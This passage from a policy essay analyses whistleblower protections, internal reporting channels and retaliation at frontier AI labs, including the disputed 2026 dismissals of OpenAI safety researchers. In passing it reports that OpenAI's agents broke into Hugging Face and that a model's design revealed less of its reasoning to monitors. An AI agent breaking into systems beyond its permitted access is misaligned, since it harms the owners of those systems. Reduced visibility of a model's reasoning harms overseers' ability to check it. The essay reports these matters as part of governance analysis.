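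None of these laws would pay her for the information, even if her report saved lives. If the lab fired her, she could recover some of what she had lost, plus a few thousand dollars in New York or California. Even the double back pay in S. 1792 would go only to people who can prove retaliation. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, enough to fund a large reward within weeks, but it would not give whistleblowers a share.

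### Fewer people who can safely report

Suppose the lab skipped the test without breaking any law, and ten people in California know about it. Three are evaluators covered by SB 53 who reasonably believe that the model poses a catastrophic risk. The other seven work on speed, data and product design. If those seven stay silent because they have no protection, any report has to come from the evaluators.

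In the simplest version of the volunteer's dilemma, a smaller group would help, because each evaluator has fewer people to wait for. In the earlier example, the chance that nobody reports falls from 36 percent with ten people to 25 percent with three. But in the later version, where some people have less to lose by reporting than others, the same cut raises the chance of silence from 12 to 19 percent, because the seven people removed might include the one with almost nothing to lose. The experiments described earlier also give little reason to think that a smaller group would do better.

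Protecting only a few employees does more harm when people will speak only as a group. In the earlier example of a joint report, speaking was worthwhile only if at least three people spoke. If the law protects only three evaluators, one refusal ends the plan, but if it protects ten colleagues, any of 120 groups of three could come forward.

Managers who believe that only people with legal protection would dare to report will also have three suspects instead of ten.

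Bergemann and Aven's survey suggested that close teams protect their own members. If so, the colleagues most willing to report an evaluator who had faked a test might be those outside the safety team. Section 1102.5 would protect these outside colleagues if faking the test broke the law, which it might well do. But if the team had merely chosen an easy test that the framework allowed, SB 53 would protect only the evaluator's teammates.

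Wider coverage would produce more mistaken reports, especially from people who do not understand the tests. It would harm secrecy less than labs might fear, because safety evaluators already know some of the most sensitive facts, and SB 53 lets them report. Legislators who want to protect trade secrets can limit who may receive a report instead of who may make one. S. 1792 does this by covering everyone who works for the lab but protecting only reports to officials and to people inside the company.

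Staff would also need to know that the law covered them. SB 53 requires labs to explain its whistleblower rights only to covered employees. Other staff in California may see the general whistleblower notice that employers must display, but they are unlikely to learn from it that skipping a promised safety test is now illegal.

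## Internal channels and the treatment of staff who raise concerns

A researcher who learns that her lab skipped a biological-weapons test will probably tell someone inside the company before she looks up whistleblower law. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page that calls on labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, about three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first raised the problem with their employer.

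AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that 95 percent of the retaliation cases the SEC has documented involve people who reported internally first. If both figures described the same group, people who reported internally first would suffer retaliation about six times as often as the others. The groups differ, so this is only a rough guide, but a company can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect people from retaliation unless they have reported to the SEC.

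### What a working channel needs

Suppose one of six evaluators wants to report that her manager had a safety test run on an older version of a model. She may want to stay anonymous, but an investigator will have questions, such as which test and version she means. An online inbox run by an outside company can let the two exchange messages without revealing her name, though the details could still narrow the source to the six people who knew about the test.

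The investigator should not work for the manager who ordered the test, or for an executive who wants the model released on time. The investigator also needs to understand the test or have help from someone who does. The National Whistleblower Center advises people to be especially wary of channels run by a company's lawyers, who have to act in the company's interest rather than the whistleblower's.

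Deadlines matter because a complaint about a release loses much of its value once the model is out. The EU's Whistleblower Directive gives companies seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to tell the whistleblower what they have done about it, which is too long if the model comes out in two weeks.

The evaluator also needs to hear what happened. Without an answer, she cannot tell whether the lab is fixing the problem or ignoring it, so she does not know whether to go to a regulator. An answer would also help her five colleagues, who may be waiting for someone else to report. The lab could tell the whole team that it is reviewing the test without revealing who complained.

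If senior executives approved the release, an employee who is concerned about it needs a way to reach the board without going through them. She also needs written permission to contact the authorities at any time without telling the company, because asking for permission would identify her. That permission gives managers a reason to take internal reports seriously, since they know she can go to the authorities.

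### What the labs promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The table shows the scores for the features described above.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
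| Is the policy public? | Yes | In part | No | No | No |
| Anonymous reports with replies | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impartial person to receive reports | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedback within three months | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate channel for complaints about executives | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear right to report outside | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
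| NDAs cannot block safety reports | 7 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The scores are only a rough guide, because a zero can mean that the institute found no information, and at least one zero looks like a mistake. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises that staff can report anonymously through its Integrity Line and get replies without revealing who they are. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) had given OpenAI a 10 on the same point.

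Reviewers also disagree about complaints against executives. The institute gave OpenAI full marks, but AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no commitment to handle complaints about senior leaders separately. OpenAI says only that it may notify the board's audit committee, depending on how serious the allegations are.

OpenAI's policy is the most detailed public one, and it treats misconduct and safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved. For some complaints, including retaliation, the company may check in again with the person who made the report 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

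When staff raise a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team and technical experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that it involves a business decision the right people have already made. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation.

The difference could determine how the evaluator's complaint is handled. If her manager deliberately broke OpenAI's safety policy by testing the older version, that is misconduct, and she can expect an investigation. If he believed the older version was close enough, the compliance team might only confirm that he had the authority to decide. Staff who complain that managers know about a danger and have accepted it would often get this weaker process.

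Anthropic has published its policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, but not its policies on other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through a system run by NAVEX, an outside company. When Anthropic published the policy in December 2025, reports went to Jared Kaplan, a company founder who, as Responsible Scaling Officer, was the executive in charge of the framework. Complaints about him went to Anthropic's president.

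Google's public code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. It scores well partly because of Google's answers to the institute's survey. Outsiders, including people deciding whether to take a job there, cannot check those answers against the policy.

Meta has published its harassment policy, and its code of conduct mentions a whistleblower policy that the public cannot read. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it was writing a procedure for AI risks, under which reports would go to its chief AI officer, among others. The institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, citing the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee whom an arbitrator ordered to stop promoting her critical memoir.

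xAI has no public policy. It has stated that its staff can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, and it gave the institute some further details in 2025.

These promises may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that employees generally cannot enforce a company policy in court unless the company says they can, and that standard American employment contracts leave managers free to dismiss people. OpenAI's policy also does not commit to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though AIWI accepts that the company may provide them anyway.

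### The campaign to publish policies

AIWI began its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI lab staff, lawyers and academics. It asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral to publish their whistleblowing policies in full. It also asked them to publish results, such as the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, and how many people had left the company after reporting a concern.

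Of the six companies, OpenAI was the first to publish a whistleblowing policy, a three-page document from October 2024. Anthropic published a partial policy in December 2025. OpenAI replaced its policy in January 2026 with a 13-page version, which AIWI says fully or partly adopted 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. By mid-2026, the other four companies had not published a full policy, and none of the six had published results.

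It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign achieved. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting its policy when the group's comments arrived. AIWI describes Anthropic as the first lab to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, but SB 53's requirement for an anonymous channel took effect two weeks later. By publishing, Anthropic still did more than the law requires.

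Statistics on whistleblowing cases would be more useful than policies. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published such statistics. It also cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. But a lab that received almost no safety reports in a year should not assume that its staff have no concerns.

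### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

OpenAI had the most detailed published policy on raising concerns of any frontier lab when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pressed the company to keep its models' reasoning visible to the people monitoring them. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

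The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

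The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI gave them no written explanation. Korbak wrote that he had heard only that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job (post reproduced in The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him for raising safety concerns. Balesni had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He says OpenAI allowed him to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. According to Balesni, OpenAI's investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing information to the press, which Greenblatt denies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's view that the company dismissed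 all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. In her account, published by Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. She says she later opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that harsh criticism was part of daily work there. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's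 access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute from this evidence. OpenAI had reason to investigate a leak, and its January policy already listed the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. But the company has published no evidence against the three researchers, all of whom had argued for more outside scrutiny. Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak says disappearing messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley, so the researchers may have broken a rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly against its critics. Testing this would require knowing how the company treated other staff who used Signal.

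The case also shows why it can be hard to organise a joint report privately. Managers can search company systems, but at OpenAI using a private messaging app may itself be grounds for dismissal. Disappearing messages hide a conversation from managers, but they also destroy the record that could clear an employee accused of leaking.

The three researchers do not appear to have sued. If they do, they might struggle to show that the law protected what they said, because SB 53 does not cover conversations with outside evaluators such as METR, and a concern about a future design might not count as a specific danger. A lawsuit might still make some of OpenAI's evidence public.

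OpenAI has since said that it tested having researchers from METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, work inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI removed some of the findings METR could share. In mid-October Anthropic announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic told employees what they may not share with METR, including the designs of its models. Such a rule would have made it easier to judge whether Korbak and Balesni had gone too far.

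### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for sexual conversations with ChatGPT and doubted the company could keep it away from children. OpenAI told her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

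OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Three disputed episodes in two and a half years do not prove a policy of retaliation. OpenAI has thousands of employees, and journalists are more likely to report the dismissal of a known critic. Colleagues may still notice that in each case the company gave a reason unrelated to safety and published no evidence for it.

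### What colleagues learn when the reasons stay private

Suppose an engineer at a lab thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its managers punish people for raising safety concerns. The lab then dismisses three outspoken safety researchers. She thinks the chance of such dismissals is 50 percent at a lab that punishes dissent and 5 percent at one that does not. By Bayes' rule, she should now be about 71 percent sure that managers punish dissent.

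The lab could bring her estimate back down to 20 percent by showing her evidence of a leak, if such evidence were ten times as likely to exist after a fair dismissal as after an unfair one. But the lab may be unable to show her anything without exposing private information or weakening its position in a lawsuit. The board could instead hire an outside lawyer to review the dismissal and publish only the conclusion. Staff would have to trust the lawyer, but they would no longer have to guess whether a dismissal was fair from who had lost their job.

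Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argue that silence is often a shared climate rather than a series of individual choices. It tends to start with managers who fear negative feedback, or who believe that employees are self-interested, that managers know best and that disagreement is unhealthy. These managers centralise decisions and react badly to criticism. As employees compare experiences, they come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous, even if they have never tried it. The paper does not test this theory, but later interviews by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) support part of it. Of the 40 employees interviewed, 85 percent recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss.

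Korbak says former colleagues have told the three researchers that they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is a party to the dispute, and frightened staff may be more likely than others to contact him. But if he is right, the dismissals could also weaken outside audits. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on".

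Silence can also mislead people about what their colleagues think. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately doubt something, but each believes the others do not because nobody says so. Prentice and Miller (1993) found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. Westphal and Bednar (2005) found that outside directors of poorly performing American companies tended to underestimate how many fellow directors shared their doubts about the company's strategy, which made them less likely to voice those doubts.

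In the earlier example of a joint report, each engineer on a team of ten would speak if she thought each colleague was at least 20 percent likely to do so. Suppose the true figure is 40 percent, but after a dismissal everyone stops complaining and each engineer guesses 10 percent. All ten then stay silent. An anonymous survey that revealed the true figure could be enough to get them to speak. It could also show that few people share the concern, in which case an engineer would at least know that she had to decide on her own.

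Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of AI lab staff on whether they trust their internal channels. AIWI has interviewed current and former staff and contractors, and reports that many do not know about or understand their company's system. Some suspect reporting would be useless or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. At least one former insider said managers would automatically hear about anyone who took whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and those who distrust their employers may be more willing to talk to it.

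Labs could easily collect better evidence. The Future of Life Institute suggests surveying staff anonymously, with a target of at least 70 percent agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A lab should publish the result for the whole company, since answers from a team of six would be easy to trace to individuals. It could repeat the survey after any disputed dismissal to check whether Korbak's warning had come true.

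### Resigning in public

Some staff who have lost faith in internal channels resign and explain why. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack. As he left, he warned that some AI researchers think their products have a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity, and the warning spread widely. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of pacing AI research, though other events that summer had also pushed them towards it.

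A resignation is hard to dismiss as self-interested if the person gives up a lot of money. It can also reduce pluralistic ignorance, because colleagues who shared the concern learn that they were not alone. A company cannot fire someone who has already left, though it may still enforce her NDA.

But resigning is expensive and often reveals little. The evaluator with $2 million in unvested equity would lose all of it by resigning. If she reported instead and had an even chance of keeping her job, her expected loss would be $1 million. If she resigned and respected her NDA, she could describe her fears but not the failed test. She would also be unable to see what the lab did next, and no government would pay her for a warning that contained no evidence of a violation.

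Her departure may make later reports less likely, too. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when the people who care most about quality leave, an organisation loses the people most likely to complain. Suppose two people on a team of ten would each report a serious problem half the time, and the other eight would each do so 5 percent of the time. If they decide independently, the chance that someone reports is about 83 percent. If the two resign and nobody replaces them, the chance falls to about 34 percent.

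### What a reward does when staff trust the channel, and when they do not

Suppose a fix for the safety problem would be worth $500,000 to the evaluator, and she can report the problem internally or to a regulator. The table gives illustrative figures for a lab where she trusts the internal channel and one where she does not.

| Report | Chance of a fix | Expected cost to her | Net value without a reward |
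|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, trusted channel | 80% | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| Internal, distrusted channel | 10% | $200,000 | −$150,000 |
| To a regulator | 50% | $400,000 | −$150,000 |

Without a reward, she reports internally at the first lab and stays silent at the second. A reward worth $300,000 to her, after allowing for the chance that she never receives it, raises the value of going to the regulator to $150,000. She still prefers the internal channel at the first lab, but she now goes to the regulator at the second. So a moderate reward mostly affects labs whose staff distrust them, which are also the labs where an outside report is most needed.

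A reward worth more than $500,000 would draw her away from even the trusted channel. At $600,000, going to the regulator is worth $450,000, $100,000 more than reporting internally. The SEC's rule on internal reports would remove most of this difference. If she could tell the lab first and still claim the full reward from the regulator if the lab did nothing, reporting internally would be worth $440,000. If she could also earn part of the reward when the lab fixed the problem and reported itself, she would probably report internally first. The SEC's 120-day window is too long for AI, though, because a lab could release a model and its successor in that time. An AI law should encourage staff to go to the regulator much sooner if a release is close.

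Legislators should be careful about making internal reporting compulsory. At the lab with the distrusted channel, a reward worth $300,000 would persuade the evaluator to go to the regulator. If the law made her report internally first, she would risk another $200,000 for a 10 percent chance of a fix. The two steps together would leave her about $15,000 worse off than saying nothing, so she would stay silent.

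The vehicle-safety programme lets employees skip internal reporting if they reasonably expect retaliation. But an employee cannot be sure that an agency will later find her fear reasonable, especially if the company has kept its reasons for earlier dismissals private. An AI law could instead require internal reporting only at labs whose channels had passed an independent audit. The audit would include a check on what had happened to people who used the channels, and no lab has published results showing that it could pass.
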